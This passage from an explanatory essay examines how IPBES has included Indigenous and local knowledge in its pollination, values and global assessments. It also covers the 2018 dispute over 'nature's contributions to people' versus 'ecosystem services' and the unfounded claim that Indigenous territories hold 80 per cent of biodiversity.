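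There are good reasons to let the holders of each knowledge system check its claims themselves. Hill, Adem and colleagues describe how scientists have taken Indigenous and local knowledge out of its setting and condensed it until it lost its meaning, and how communities came to fear that their knowledge would be stolen. Scientists have also tended to test what elders know while seldom inviting elders to test scientific knowledge.

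But an assessment has to rank evidence, because governments want to know which findings they can rely on. IPBES grades its findings by how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In the 2017 approach, governments told authors to apply these grades to local knowledge too, and to describe differences that arise from different ideas of what exists and how people can know it. Suppose foresters conclude that a farming method destroys forest, and elders, after checking by their own standards, conclude that it sustains forest. If no common standard applies to both bodies of evidence, the authors can report both conclusions but cannot say which is better supported, and a government can choose whichever it prefers. The part of the approach on assessments has no procedure for this situation.

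The pollination assessment did not keep the knowledge systems apart in practice. It reports that the Kani people of southern India use the honey of a stingless bee against many infections, and that clinical trials have confirmed traditional knowledge of its medicinal value. SwedBio warns against this kind of validation. The trials were also a poor test of that knowledge, because doctors gave patients honey mixed with coffee, and only for a cough that persisted after an infection.

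A better example in the same chapter concerns neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. French beekeepers suspected that these chemicals harmed their bees. They collected evidence, protested and went to court, and a committee of scientists then identified risks that matched what several beekeepers had seen in the field. The European Union restricted the chemicals. American beekeepers also collected evidence, but the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed it as anecdotal and wanted definitive proof of harm first. According to Hill, Kwapong and colleagues, the responses differed because European regulators worried more about overlooking real harm, while American regulators worried more about restricting a harmless product.

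That case counts against a strict rule that each system should check only its own claims. The European beekeepers gained from having scientists examine their observations, and the scientists gained a question worth studying. It seems more workable to let a community decide what it knows, what that knowledge means and what it will share, and to let anyone test a claim about bees or forests that both sides can state in the same terms. Elders and ecologists should be equally free to challenge each other's findings. If the dispute survives, the assessment can present it with the evidence on each side. This is close to what Turnhout and her colleagues asked for in 2012. The drawback is that claims nobody can test jointly would go without a grade, and governments negotiating a short summary will find ungraded claims the easiest to cut.

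### The return to the knowledge holders at Hin Lad Nai

Knowledge holders discussed the summary for policymakers in January 2019, almost three years after governments had approved it. According to SwedBio, the starting point for the meeting was that knowledge holders had not taken part in writing the summary. SwedBio convened the dialogue with UNESCO and two Indigenous organisations from Thailand, and the Karen community of Hin Lad Nai, in the northern province of Chiang Rai, hosted it. In SwedBio's invitation, *Dialogue across Indigenous, local and scientific knowledge systems*, the organisers proposed to report back to people who had contributed in Panama and to work under free, prior and informed consent throughout.

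The meeting brought together 52 people from 19 countries, according to SwedBio's *Reflecting on the IPBES pollination assessment in dialogue across knowledge systems*. They walked through the forest and fields with Karen elders and discussed posters of the summary's key messages, with translation between Thai, English and Karen. They liked much of what they read, particularly the passages on secure land rights and on people's ability to decide their own farming and food policies.

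Participants would still have written the summary differently. They described pollination as one link in a wider set of relations between plants, animals and people, and wanted more about care, ethics and reciprocity. These accounts come from organisers with a stake in the Multiple Evidence Base, but the point is credible because the Guna had made it in Panama before the summary was written.

The setting also provided a current example of conflicting claims. The Karen practise rotational farming, cultivating a plot and then leaving it to regrow while they farm others. *Assessment of the role of Karen's ecological knowledge to sustain biodiversity* (2016) presents this as a sustainable system more than 300 years old, and notes that the Thai government blames it for damage to forests. Chaiprasert Phoka, a village leader, told Hill (2019) that a logging concession in the 1980s had caused the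 damage at Hin Lad Nai, and that the community had been restoring the forest ever since.

The pollination assessment found that varied farming systems are good for bees, which helps the Karen case but does not settle who damaged which forest. Old aerial photographs and the elders' memories could probably settle much of that, if each side let the other examine its evidence. The organisers were not neutral, because one of their stated aims was to win more respect for Karen farming. Tengö and colleagues had already warned that everyone in such a negotiation, including scientists, is both an expert and an interested party.

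The dialogue came too late to change the summary. IPBES applied its methods on a much larger scale in the 2019 Global Assessment and has since held some of these discussions earlier. In February 2021, participants in an online workshop reviewed the draft summary of the assessment of nature's values (their comments are published in IPBES 2021). In November 2023, another group met in Montreal to review the draft summary of the assessment of the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. Both groups could only advise, as in any review of a draft. A May 2026 study, reported in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026), describes IPBES as arguably the front-runner in work across knowledge systems and recommends that it make more ambitious changes.

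## The dispute over nature's contributions to people and the Values Assessment

In March 2017 in Bonn, the IPBES Plenary approved the approach to Indigenous and local knowledge and adopted "nature's contributions to people" (NCP) as its new main term, although most of the field used "ecosystem services". Ten months later, an article explaining the change started an angry dispute among scientists who agreed about almost everything else. In 2022 IPBES published an assessment of the underlying problem, which is that people value nature for different reasons that can conflict.

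### From services to contributions

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment divided ecosystem services into four kinds. Provisioning services include fish and timber, and regulating services include the protection mangroves give a coast against storms. Cultural services include recreation and places of spiritual importance. Supporting services, such as soil formation, make the other three possible.

Researchers turned this list into a method. Ecologists treated an ecosystem as a stock of natural capital and estimated the flow of services from it with "production functions", equations that link an ecosystem's condition to what it supplies. Economists then put a monetary value on the flow, so that a planner could compare the gain from draining a marsh with the value of the services lost. A conservation professor writing in The Conversation cites an estimate that insects contribute 57 billion dollars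 a year to farming in the United States through pollination and pest control.

Politicians took up the idea of ecosystem services, and universities built courses around it. But *Assessing nature's contributions to people* (Díaz, Pascual et al., 2018) argued that the field had become narrow. Researchers valued what they had tools to measure, so benefits that fitted neither physical units nor money received less attention. Many social scientists and Indigenous peoples kept away, which narrowed the field further, and some openly opposed it because they feared that it would turn nature into a commodity. The article appeared in *Science* and was signed by thirty people, including IPBES's chair and executive secretary.

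The term "nature's contributions to people" (NCP) covers "all the contributions, both positive and negative, of living nature" to people's quality of life. It therefore includes disease and attacks on livestock as well as food and clean water. The same animal can do both good and harm, so some people value large carnivores for keeping down wild grazing animals but resent them for killing sheep.

### Eighteen categories and two perspectives

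For reporting, Díaz and colleagues divide NCP into 18 categories in three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating | Ways in which organisms and ecosystems alter the conditions people live in | Habitat; pollination and seed dispersal; air quality; climate; ocean acidity; quantity and timing of fresh water; water quality; soils; hazards and extreme events; pests and diseases |
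| Material | Things people take from nature and use | Energy; food and feed; materials, companionship and labour; medicinal, biochemical and genetic resources |
| Non-material | Effects on how people feel and think, alone and together | Learning and inspiration; physical and psychological experiences; supporting identities |
| All three | Possibilities that nature keeps open for the future | Maintenance of options |

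Culture no longer has its own category, because Díaz and colleagues hold that it affects every contribution. The categories also overlap on purpose. Food, for example, is mainly a material contribution because people need the calories, but a festival meal also matters for its meaning.

The 18 categories belong to what the article calls the *generalising perspective*. This perspective is typical of natural science and economics and applies one set of categories everywhere so that assessors can compare places and follow trends. In this view, contributions flow from nature to people, and only people act. The *context-specific perspective* starts from how a particular community understands its relations with nature. It may group contributions around an activity such as fishing, or around a sacred tree, and the community does not claim that its grouping applies elsewhere.

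The two perspectives describe a crop on a small mixed farm differently. In the generalising perspective, the crop belongs under "food and feed". It depends on soil, water and seeds, as well as labour, machinery and the farmer's knowledge, and an assessor can compare its yield with yields on another continent. In the context-specific perspective, the same crop may be a gift, which obliges the farmer to keep the soil fertile and look after the water and the pollinators. Growing it is then a practice of care, and in some communities spirits take part in it. A minister needs yield figures to know how much grain to expect, but those figures would not show whether the obligation had been broken. Hill, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Nature's contributions to people*, point out that many farmers combine the two views.

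Some local accounts fit the 18 categories better than others. For IPBES's assessment of Europe and Central Asia, authors had little trouble categorising most of what herders and other knowledge holders told them. They also learnt things that earlier national assessments had not considered, such as the benefit of scavengers removing carcasses. The material from the pollination assessment fitted badly. In some accounts, bees and people were relatives with duties to each other, and in others, traditional government depended on the presence of bees and butterflies in the landscape.

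### The quarrel of 2018

Critics replied within weeks, arguing mainly that "ecosystem services" already covered everything "nature's contributions to people" was supposed to add. Rudolf de Groot, chair of the Ecosystem Services Partnership, a worldwide network of researchers and practitioners, wrote with colleagues that ecosystem services are by definition the contributions of natural systems to human well-being. They argued that the two terms were synonyms and that a second vocabulary would confuse policymakers and distract scientists. Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti (2018), in *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values*, objected that work on ecosystem services had long ago moved beyond ecology and economics. Leon Braat, editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, explained in an editorial, *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people"*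 (2018), why he would have rejected the *Science* article.

*RE: There is more to Nature's Contributions to People than Ecosystem Services*, a reply to de Groot by IPBES authors, shared many of his views on the usefulness of the ecosystem services concept and said that reviewing the literature on it had not been the aim. It argued that the new term made more room for the social sciences, the humanities and Indigenous and local knowledge. IPBES's accounts of how much was new had been inconsistent. The *Science* article used the phrase "paradigm shift" in a heading, but in Future Earth's *Not Just Commodities*, IPBES's executive secretary, Anne Larigauderie, called NCP an evolution of ecosystem services and a complement to them.

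The critics have the better case on the definition. Díaz and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that at first sight NCP differs little from what the Millennium Assessment meant by ecosystem services. Their main complaint is about how researchers used that definition, but they offer little evidence for it in their three-page article. Their best example also doesn't show that a new term helps. They credit context-specific knowledge for the pollination assessment's advice to strengthen traditional land tenure, but governments approved that advice a year before IPBES changed its vocabulary.

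Three years later, Hill and colleagues gave a more precise answer to the charge that nature's contributions to people merely renamed ecosystem services. They named three differences: the newer concept has overlapping groups, it treats culture differently, and it includes contributions from a single species or organism as well as from an ecosystem. They added that most categories of ecosystem services fit within its 18 categories, and that people can go on using the older concept as one cultural perspective among others. To the critics, this was a demotion, because ecosystem services had been the general term for the whole subject.

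Garry Peterson and colleagues took a middle position, reported in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A breeze of perspectives in a stormy debate*. They welcomed the attention to culture but thought "nature" a poor substitute for "ecosystems", because most people live in cities and depend on farmland, and few would call either nature. They also worried about the tone of some reactions, which had questioned the credibility of IPBES as a whole when it needed more money and firmer support from governments.

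The dispute eased in September 2018. *Nature* had published an article and an editorial about the division, and IPBES's *Correspondence in "Nature" about Ecosystem Services and Nature's Contributions to People* (2018) lists four letters in response, under the heading "United by a Common Goal". De Groot signed one of the letters, and IPBES's chair, Robert Watson, signed another.

### Kenter's alternative

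Jasper Kenter of the University of York thought that both sides were defending the wrong kind of term. In *IPBES: Don't throw out the baby whilst keeping the bathwater* (Kenter, 2018), he argued that "services" and "contributions" both imply that nature and people are separate, with benefits flowing from nature to people. Many meadows and woods are rich in species because people graze animals there or cut the trees back. When the herders leave, the species decline, and neither term covers what the herders did for the land.

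"Contributions" might be an even worse term than "services". A service implies that somebody wants it, whereas a contribution can be made without anyone asking for it. Kenter imagined a corporation that protects a piece of rainforest to make up for damage elsewhere. The corporation could advertise the forest as a contribution to people even though those living nearby had never agreed to the scheme and could not use the forest as they needed to.

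His most important objection is that such terms encourage people to treat nature as a supplier of contributions and then look for the policy option that yields the best combination of them. Opponents of ecosystem services had already objected to this calculation, and renaming the services "contributions" does not change it. The calculation also has no place for rights. If a river has a right to flow, that right is an end in itself and does not contribute to anything.

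Kenter wanted IPBES to make people's values its main concept. It would treat services, gifts, rights and mutual obligations as things that people may value, without ranking any above the rest. He borrowed a simple scheme for sorting the reasons why nature matters, in which people live *from* it, *in* it and *with* it. He also wanted assessments to cover people's general principles and aims in life, and to recognise that people often work out what they value by discussing it with others, so they may have no settled opinion for a survey to record.

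Part of this argument relies on English dictionary definitions, which matter less for a phrase debated in several languages. Hill and colleagues call the English wording an imperfect translation. But they also concede much of Kenter's case, writing that NCP is by definition a human-centred concept and that the generalising perspective can record only one-way relations. Reciprocity appears only in the context-specific perspective, which has no standard categories, so authors can easily lose it when condensing a global report.

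Kenter's proposal also has a drawback. An assessment has to report whether wild pollinators are declining, regardless of how anyone feels about them, and a headline about values is less useful for that. He replies that biophysical measures also express values, because people choose the thresholds and targets. That is true of a legal limit on nitrate in a river, but the amount of nitrate in the water is a fact whether or not there is a limit.

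### Which term people use now

Both terms remain in use. In December 2022 governments included them in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the current plan under the Convention on Biological Diversity. One of its four goals and one of its 23 targets contain the phrase "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". Under its passage on different value systems, nature can mean biodiversity or Mother Earth, and its contributions can mean ecosystem services or nature's gifts. These are the green and blue terms in IPBES's 2013 diagram. In treaty language, NCP has thus become the wider term and ecosystem services a part of it, as IPBES had presented them.

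Statisticians still use the older term, "ecosystem services". Under the UN's standard for ecosystem accounting, they record these services in physical units and in "exchange values", the market prices of comparable goods and services, because national accounts have to be comparable between countries and over time.

Researchers use both "nature's contributions to people" (NCP) and "ecosystem services". Hill and colleagues give examples of studies based on NCP, including ones on forest regrowth in south-western Europe, coffee and potato farming in Colombia, and an Indigenous protected area in Australia. The Ecosystem Services Partnership has kept its name and lists about forty working groups. There are therefore now two vocabularies, as de Groot's group feared, but the negotiators of 2022 dealt with this by using both terms in one sentence.

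### A typology of values

The Values Assessment, which the Plenary approved in Bonn in July 2022, came closer to what Kenter had asked for. According to IPBES, about 100 experts and 200 contributing authors analysed more than 13,000 publications for it. Governments had requested the assessment before the quarrel began, so Kenter's article did not prompt it, but he co-wrote its second chapter, *Conceptualizing the diverse values of nature and their contributions to people* (Anderson, Athayde and colleagues, 2022).

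The main findings are in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment regarding the diverse conceptualization* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022). Unai Pascual, one of the assessment's four co-chairs, had also been a lead author of the *Science* article. The word "value" has several meanings, and the summary separates them in a typology:

- A *world-view* is the way people understand the world and their place in it, and their *knowledge systems* are part of it.
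- *Broad values* are moral principles and aims in life, such as justice, prosperity or harmony with Mother Earth.
- *Specific values* are judgements about why something in nature matters in a particular situation. They can be instrumental, relational or intrinsic, the three kinds that the conceptual framework already distinguished.
- *Value indicators* are the measures or descriptions that people use to express this importance, such as tonnes of fish, income or an account of a ritual.

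Pascual and colleagues use Kenter's three prepositions and a fourth, and illustrate them with the example of a river. People who live *from* the river value the fish they eat. Those who live *with* it hold that the fish have a right to thrive regardless of what people need, and those who live *in* its landscape value it as the place they belong to. People who live *as* nature regard the river as sacred or as a member of the family. Someone can hold all four views, and Pascual and colleagues rank none above another.

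The typology corrects an oddity in IPBES's earlier classification, which had put living in balance with Mother Earth among the human-centred values. Pascual and colleagues treat legal rights for Mother Earth as an application of a nature-centred world-view. They also link the term "ecosystem services" mainly with instrumental values, a reading that de Groot and Maes had rejected.

### What 1,163 valuation studies measured

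The assessment's third chapter reviews more than 50 methods of *valuation*, the deliberate work of finding out and recording what people value in nature. The methods fall into four families. Nature-based methods measure nature itself, for instance by mapping where a landscape stores water. Statement-based methods ask people what matters to them, in a survey or a group discussion. Behaviour-based methods infer values from what people do, such as how much more they pay for a house near a park. Integrated methods combine several kinds of information.

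To see how researchers use these methods, the authors identified about 79,000 studies, took a sample from those published between 2010 and 2020, and examined 1,163 in depth. Some of the results are these:

| What the authors looked for | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Nature-based methods | 68% |
| Instrumental values | 74% |
| More than one way of relating to nature (living from, with, in or as) | under 10% |
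| Any involvement of stakeholders | 44% |
| Stakeholders consulted on the findings | 2% |
| Stakeholders involved in every step | 1% |

This is better evidence for the 2018 complaint than anything in the *Science* article. Most researchers studied nature as a means to human ends and used the people concerned mainly as sources of data, whatever the definition of ecosystem services allowed. But the review does not show that the term caused this. The most common methods came from natural science rather than economics, and a researcher can measure timber in the same way under the heading of NCP. The figures are also less exact than they look. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2023), a *Nature* article by many of the same people, puts the share of studies without any participation at 62 per cent, which would leave 38 per cent with some.

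Fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies report that anyone used their results in a policy decision. Actual use may be higher, because researchers who publish before a decision is made cannot report any use. But the share has not risen in three decades, and economic studies report use no more often than others. This weakens the common defence of monetary valuation that governments listen to it.

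The review also depends on academic literature, in which the methods of Indigenous peoples and local communities hardly appear. The chapter's section on these methods describes patrols in which community members check the soil, pasture and numbers of wild animals on their land. The community then decides where to move its herds or how many animals hunters may take. Some communities also consult ancestors or spirits. Pascual and colleagues warn that scholars still know little about such practices, and that outsiders may misrepresent them by forcing them into the four families. The four families therefore cover academic methods, and the chapter describes Indigenous practices separately.

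### When values conflict

Pascual and colleagues distinguish values by how far they can be brought together. Values are *comparable* when one measure applies to all of them. An agency can compare a dam's cost with its economic benefits in money, or the hectares of habitat a mine destroys with the hectares its owner restores. Values are *compatible* when their measures differ but share some feature, such as a location. A planner can lay a map of fish stocks over maps of incomes and religious sites to see where a project would help one and harm another.

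Other values are *incommensurable*, meaning they share no common measure or feature. A development may bring jobs and destroy a sacred site, and no number of jobs makes up for the site. The Values Assessment advises decision makers to consider such values *in parallel*, through respectful discussion with the people affected. This also gives officials a way to approach exchanging one forest for another, a problem the conceptual framework had left unresolved.

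In the *Nature* article, Pascual and colleagues apply the typology to Chilika Lagoon in India. The lagoon had been on the international list of important wetlands since 1981, and in 1993 it was added to a register of endangered sites because fish farming and construction had damaged it. Conservationists, traditional fishers, fish farmers and other farmers all suffered. A special authority took charge of the restoration and considered the fishers' incomes, the variety of fish, religious sites and the bond between the fishers and the lagoon's Irrawaddy dolphins. By 2001 the lagoon had recovered enough to leave the register, and it is the only wetland in Asia to have done so. The case shows that officials can act on several kinds of value at once, but it does not show that the typology helps them do so, because the restoration ended two decades before the typology existed.

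Pascual and colleagues accept that considering values in parallel does not tell anyone what to decide. They write that the incommensurability of values does not give any of them priority, and that societies need agreed principles for such choices, such as the precautionary principle that some already use when the consequences of a decision are unknown. They also warn that powerful participants can manipulate a discussion. Fewer than 1 per cent of the studies they reviewed had kept values separate and discussed them in parallel, so researchers have hardly tested the procedure that Pascual and colleagues recommend for the hardest cases.

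The general advice to take local values seriously has more evidence behind it. The *Nature* article cites an analysis of more than 8,000 evaluations of protected areas, which found that management works better where communities take part. It also cites a review of 171 studies, in which both nature and people benefited more often when local people were given authority. These results support sharing power with people who live in a protected area, which a government can do without any typology.

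The assessment handled disagreement about the future in a similar way. Governments approved a passage that lists the "green economy", "degrowth", "Earth stewardship" and "nature protection" as possible routes to sustainability, along with philosophies of living well. The green economy relies on better technology and reformed economic institutions, while supporters of degrowth want rich societies to produce and consume less. People with opposing views on economic growth can therefore cite the same passage. Governments did agree on one substantive criticism, that political and economic decisions give too much weight to nature's market values. This finding takes a firmer position than the list of options, but it leaves each government to decide how much weight those values should have.

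Some of the assessment's authors have kept working on how to use local values in policy without losing their local context. In a 2025 proposal described by iDiv, a German centre for biodiversity research, Austin Himes and colleagues suggest asking each community how it understands its relationship to a place. Officials could then ask the same question in different places without assuming they will get the same answer.

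### The experience of the third chapter's team

Knowledge holders took part earlier in this assessment than in the one on pollination. Participants at a workshop in Paris in March 2019 discussed how to frame it. *Report of the first ILK dialogue workshop for the IPBES values assessment* (Cariño, Figueroa and colleagues, 2019) has nine authors, including Mariaelena Huambachano, who also joined the team responsible for Indigenous and local knowledge in the third chapter.

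She and two other members of that team later described the work in *Making room for meaningful inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge* (Huambachano, Nemogá Soto and Mwampamba, 2025). They describe themselves as Indigenous scholars and experts on Indigenous and local knowledge from the Global South. They credit IPBES with significant progress and cite their own experience as proof that scholars like them are worth including. They also see room for improvement and recommend that future assessments actively involve Indigenous peoples and local communities, along with their knowledge systems and ancestral wisdom. Of the three, only Tuyeni Mwampamba is among the 22 authors named on the summary for policymakers, the part governments read most closely.

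*Inclusion in body and mind* (Subramanian, Kelemen and colleagues, 2025), written by contributors to the sixth chapter, on putting diverse values into policy, was more critical. It draws on the reflections of an Indigenous scholar who took part in IPBES, and distinguishes including people's knowledge (the "mind") from including the people themselves, with the power to act and to bring in their own networks (the "body"). For example, an author who cites an elder's published account of a river includes the elder's knowledge without including the elder. Subramanian and colleagues find that decision makers often lack the money, staff and culturally sensitive procedures needed for full participation, and they want Indigenous peoples and local communities to represent themselves.

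## Indigenous and local knowledge in the 2019 Global Assessment

The pollination assessment covered one subject and put most of its Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) in one chapter. The Global Assessment, whose summary governments approved in Paris in May 2019, used ILK to draw conclusions about forests, fisheries, crops and wildlife worldwide.

*Biodiversity Governance*, an article published four years earlier, had advised against expecting much from such an attempt. It accepted that people everywhere have deep knowledge that helps with environmental problems, but mostly with local ones. It warned that it was risky to assume a global assessment could include many different Indigenous groups and use their knowledge for IPBES's purposes, and it considered IPBES's formal procedures unsuited to communication across cultures.

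In *How ecological assessments can benefit from engagement with Indigenous and local knowledge*, Pamela McElwee, a contributor to the Global Assessment, calls it the first global ecological assessment to draw on ILK systematically. She and her colleagues describe their methods in a longer article in the *Journal of Applied Ecology* so that people running other assessments can learn from them.

### How the authors gathered the knowledge

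A group of authors from across the assessment led the work. The group had 28 coordinating lead authors and lead authors, and 32 contributing authors. The contributing authors, more than half of the group, joined without a formal nomination, which let the lead authors bring in specialists whom no government had put forward.

The group worked from three guiding questions, much like those governments had suggested in the 2017 approach. It then drew up 36 more specific questions for the chapters.

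The Global Assessment also had to decide whose knowledge counted as Indigenous or local. There are an estimated 5,000 Indigenous groups, with 300 to 370 million members, and local communities probably include well over a billion people. Neither term has an agreed international definition, and some governments do not recognise the groups in their own countries. The assessment relied on how people identify themselves. It also kept the data from its literature review separate by group, so that people using different definitions could still use them.

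McElwee and her colleagues spread Indigenous and local knowledge through all the chapters instead of giving it a separate one, so anyone writing about the state of ecosystems or about policy had to consider it too. But this makes it hard for readers to see how much local knowledge the assessment contains, or which conclusions would change without it.

The authors searched for evidence in journals and through search engines, and reviewed about 3,000 sources. They added earlier IPBES assessments, proceedings of dialogue workshops, and maps and other geographical data. They also put out an online call for contributions to find material in languages other than English and in non-academic forms. Indigenous peoples and local communities could also meet the authors in person and comment on drafts.

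These routes gave communities very different amounts of control. In meetings, elders could correct an author who had misunderstood something. The literature search captured their knowledge only if a researcher had already published it, and in that researcher's words. A side event at the UN's forum on Indigenous issues in New York in April 2019 gave people another chance to discuss the coming assessment, but governments were due to start negotiating the summary within weeks, so the discussion could hardly affect the draft.

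### A quarter of the world's land

The assessment's most famous finding, that about a million species face extinction, did not depend on indigenous and local knowledge. Scientists started from an estimated 8 million animal and plant species, three quarters of them insects. They tentatively estimated that about 10 per cent of insect species are threatened. For other species they used about 25 per cent, the average for well-studied groups. This gives roughly 600,000 threatened insect species and 500,000 others.

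The best-known finding about Indigenous peoples is that they traditionally own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land (Díaz, Settele and colleagues, 2019). This includes about 35 per cent of the area that governments formally protect, and about 35 per cent of all remaining land with very little human intervention. *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report*, which presents these figures, grades them "established but incomplete".

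The figures come from overlaying maps. Stephen Garnett of Charles Darwin University in Australia led a 2018 study that mapped Indigenous peoples' lands worldwide. His team compared these lands with protected areas and with a map of the "human footprint", an index of human pressure on the land, and counted places with a low score as having little intervention. The finding is thus knowledge about Indigenous peoples that scientists produced with their own methods, and it does not rest on what any Indigenous person knows about nature. The inclusion of ILK may still explain why the finding is so prominent in the Global Assessment.

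The figure of a quarter covers land that Indigenous peoples "own, manage, use or occupy". This includes land to which they have no legal title, and management includes hunting, fishing and herding in the sources used. Indigenous peoples therefore control much less than a quarter of the land. The overlap with protected areas can also be misread, because governments created some parks by taking land from the people who lived there.

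Local communities' land is additional to that of Indigenous peoples. Díaz and colleagues write that farmers, fishers, herders and others manage "significant areas" but give no total. McElwee blurs the distinction between the two groups when she writes that together they control, use or manage 25 to 28 per cent of the world's land.

Díaz and colleagues also report that nature is generally declining more slowly on Indigenous peoples' land than elsewhere, but that it is declining there too, along with the knowledge of how to manage it. They also grade this finding "established but incomplete". They are more confident that Indigenous peoples and local communities have helped to limit deforestation, and grade that finding "well established", which means that there is plenty of evidence and it agrees.

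Slower decline on Indigenous lands does not prove that Indigenous management is the cause, because many of these lands are far from roads and markets, and loggers may not have reached them yet. Later research partly addresses this problem. *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples* (Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that compared Indigenous lands with protected areas of similar habitat and location. The Indigenous lands had at least as many species and fewer alien ones, and had kept a similar share of their habitat. Remoteness alone would not explain why they do about as well as protected areas in comparable places.

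In the summary, Díaz and colleagues note that unsustainable local practices are becoming more common in some regions as ways of life change and outside pressures grow.

### What hunters and herders observe

A third finding came much more directly from ILK. People who live from the land watch for signs of change, which the Global Assessment calls local indicators. Hunters in some Indigenous communities in Canada and New Zealand, for example, judge the condition of wild animals by their fat, and in some areas the animals seem to be getting smaller and less healthy. The Global Assessment compiled hundreds of these indicators, and 72 per cent showed negative trends in the nature on which local livelihoods depend. This finding was again graded "established but incomplete".

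McElwee gives examples in five groups:

| What the indicators track | Number of indicators | Examples | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of resources | 74 | Distance people walk to hunt; length of the harvest season; daily catch | 83% |
| Populations of wild species | 283 | Abundance of culturally important species | 56% |
| Health of wild animals | 88 | Behaviour; colour of fat | 80% |
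| New pests and alien species | 25 | More frequent pests | 95% |
| Mix of species in a landscape | 59 | Share of rangeland plants that livestock will eat; appearance of new species | 81% |

The groups contain 529 indicators. If every indicator counts equally, about 68 per cent are negative, which is close to the figure in the summary. If each of the five groups counts equally, the share rises to 79 per cent, because the largest group is also the least negative. No weighting is obviously correct, and most readers of the summary would not know that one had to be chosen.

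### What the global figure leaves out

McElwee writes that it is challenging to combine many separate observations from indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) into one statement, because ILK often concerns particular places, whereas the main purpose of most assessments is to combine evidence on a larger scale.

A global total of local indicators can leave out the causes of change. When hunters have to walk further, the longer distance helps their community decide where to hunt next, and they probably have a good idea of why the animals have moved. The global total includes that distance as one negative indicator among hundreds, without the cause, which determines what anyone should do. Díaz and colleagues write that resources have become scarcer partly because Indigenous peoples have lost territory, legally and illegally, while their populations have grown. Some hunters may therefore walk further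 because someone has fenced off the nearest forest, even if it still has as many animals as before.

The 72 per cent is a share of indicators, not of land, species or people. An indicator that one village uses may count as much as one that herders use across a mountain range. Two indicators from the same place may reflect a single cause, such as a new road. Researchers may also have worked more often in places where people were already worried, which would inflate the figure.

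The Global Assessment tried to limit these losses. Its summary tied the 72 per cent to local livelihoods and described the main trends in words, including new pests and shrinking pastures. A published figure also showed particular practices, including growing potato varieties in Peru, maintaining hay meadows in Central Europe and restoring degraded land in Niger. According to the caption, the pictures illustrate the range of contributions but do not represent it.

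Governments have offices that gather weather records or farm statistics and pass them on for national and global totals. According to Díaz and colleagues, the lack of similar institutions for the observations of Indigenous peoples and local communities prevented a more detailed synthesis in the Global Assessment. Díaz and colleagues also acknowledge that the regional and global scenarios in the assessment do not explicitly consider the views and rights of Indigenous peoples, or the kind of development those peoples want.

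Scientific data also lose detail when they are combined. The Living Planet Index, which the assessment also cites, combines trends in vertebrate populations around the world, and a fall in the index does not explain why any one population shrank. Ecologists can, however, go back to counts they made by similar methods, whereas local indicators were never meant to be added together. Adding them up still helps the people who supplied them. A regulator can dismiss one hunter's report as an anecdote, as American officials did with the beekeepers' evidence on insecticides, but will find it harder to dismiss hundreds of reports from different continents. The 72 per cent figure is good evidence that people in many places see nature deteriorating around them, but it does not reliably measure how much nature has deteriorated.

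### More time, more money and a separate chapter

McElwee concludes from the work that an assessment needs a deliberate plan for ILK from the start, including contacts with networks of people who hold different world views, and extra money and time to carry it out. She gives no figure for either. The parts that communities value most are likely to cost the most, because meetings require travel, interpreters and hosts, while a literature search needs only researchers and a library.

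IPBES has since made dialogue a regular part of its assessments. Its *Indigenous and Local Knowledge Dialogue Reports* lists three meetings for the assessment of the sustainable use of wild species. Participants discussed the framing and main questions in Paris on 6 and 7 May 2019, two days after the end of the session that approved the Global Assessment. They reviewed the first draft in Montreal that October, and the second draft and the summary online in May 2021. The assessment of nature's values followed the same sequence, so in both cases knowledge holders could comment on the questions before the authors began to answer them.

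IPBES has also changed its position on a separate chapter. The scope of the second global assessment includes a chapter on multiple knowledge systems, with a focus on ILK (IPBES, 2025). The chapter will give this knowledge its own authors and a fixed amount of space, and readers will be able to find it. However, other chapters' authors may then leave the subject to their colleagues, which McElwee's group had wanted to avoid.

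### The claim that 80 per cent of biodiversity lies in Indigenous territories

While IPBES was publishing its cautious figures, many people were repeating the much more striking claim that Indigenous peoples' territories contain 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity. Fernández-Llamazares and twelve colleagues, three of whom identify as Indigenous, showed in *Nature* in September 2024 that this claim has no basis. The twelve colleagues included Garnett and the anthropologist Eduardo Brondízio, a co-chair of the Global Assessment.

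In 2002, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development issued a paper by Indigenous people which stated, without giving a source, that they "nurture 80% of the world's biodiversity" on their ancestral lands. A search of two databases of academic literature found no earlier trace of the claim. Four more reports made similar statements over the next six years, and then a 2008 World Bank report made the figure popular with academics.

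Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues followed the citations back and found two other statements that writers had apparently misread:

- The *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity* of 2001 stated that one or more Indigenous peoples lived in nearly 80 per cent of the world's 136 terrestrial ecoregions, which are large areas with distinct natural communities. In 2009 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization cited this as evidence that about 80 per cent of the remaining biodiversity was in Indigenous territories.
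- The World Bank cited a 2005 publication by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington. The nearest statement in it was that seven Indigenous communities in the Philippines had kept over 80 per cent of their original forest cover.

A people may live in only a small part of an ecoregion, so the encyclopedia's figure does not measure how much land Indigenous peoples occupy. The Philippine figure covers only seven communities.

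No study could establish the number, because calculating it would require dividing biodiversity into units and mapping them all. Biodiversity includes variety within species and among ecosystems, which nobody can add up into one total. Even a count of species alone would fail, because scientists have yet to describe millions of them and know little about where most of the others live. These gaps are especially large on Indigenous lands.

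Still, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues found the claim in 348 documents, including 186 peer-reviewed articles. The biodiversity convention, the conservation group WWF and a news article in *Nature* itself had repeated it. Only two documents had questioned it: a blog post and, in a footnote, a policy brief by a consortium that supports Indigenous and community territories. Some Indigenous leaders told the researchers that they avoided the figure.

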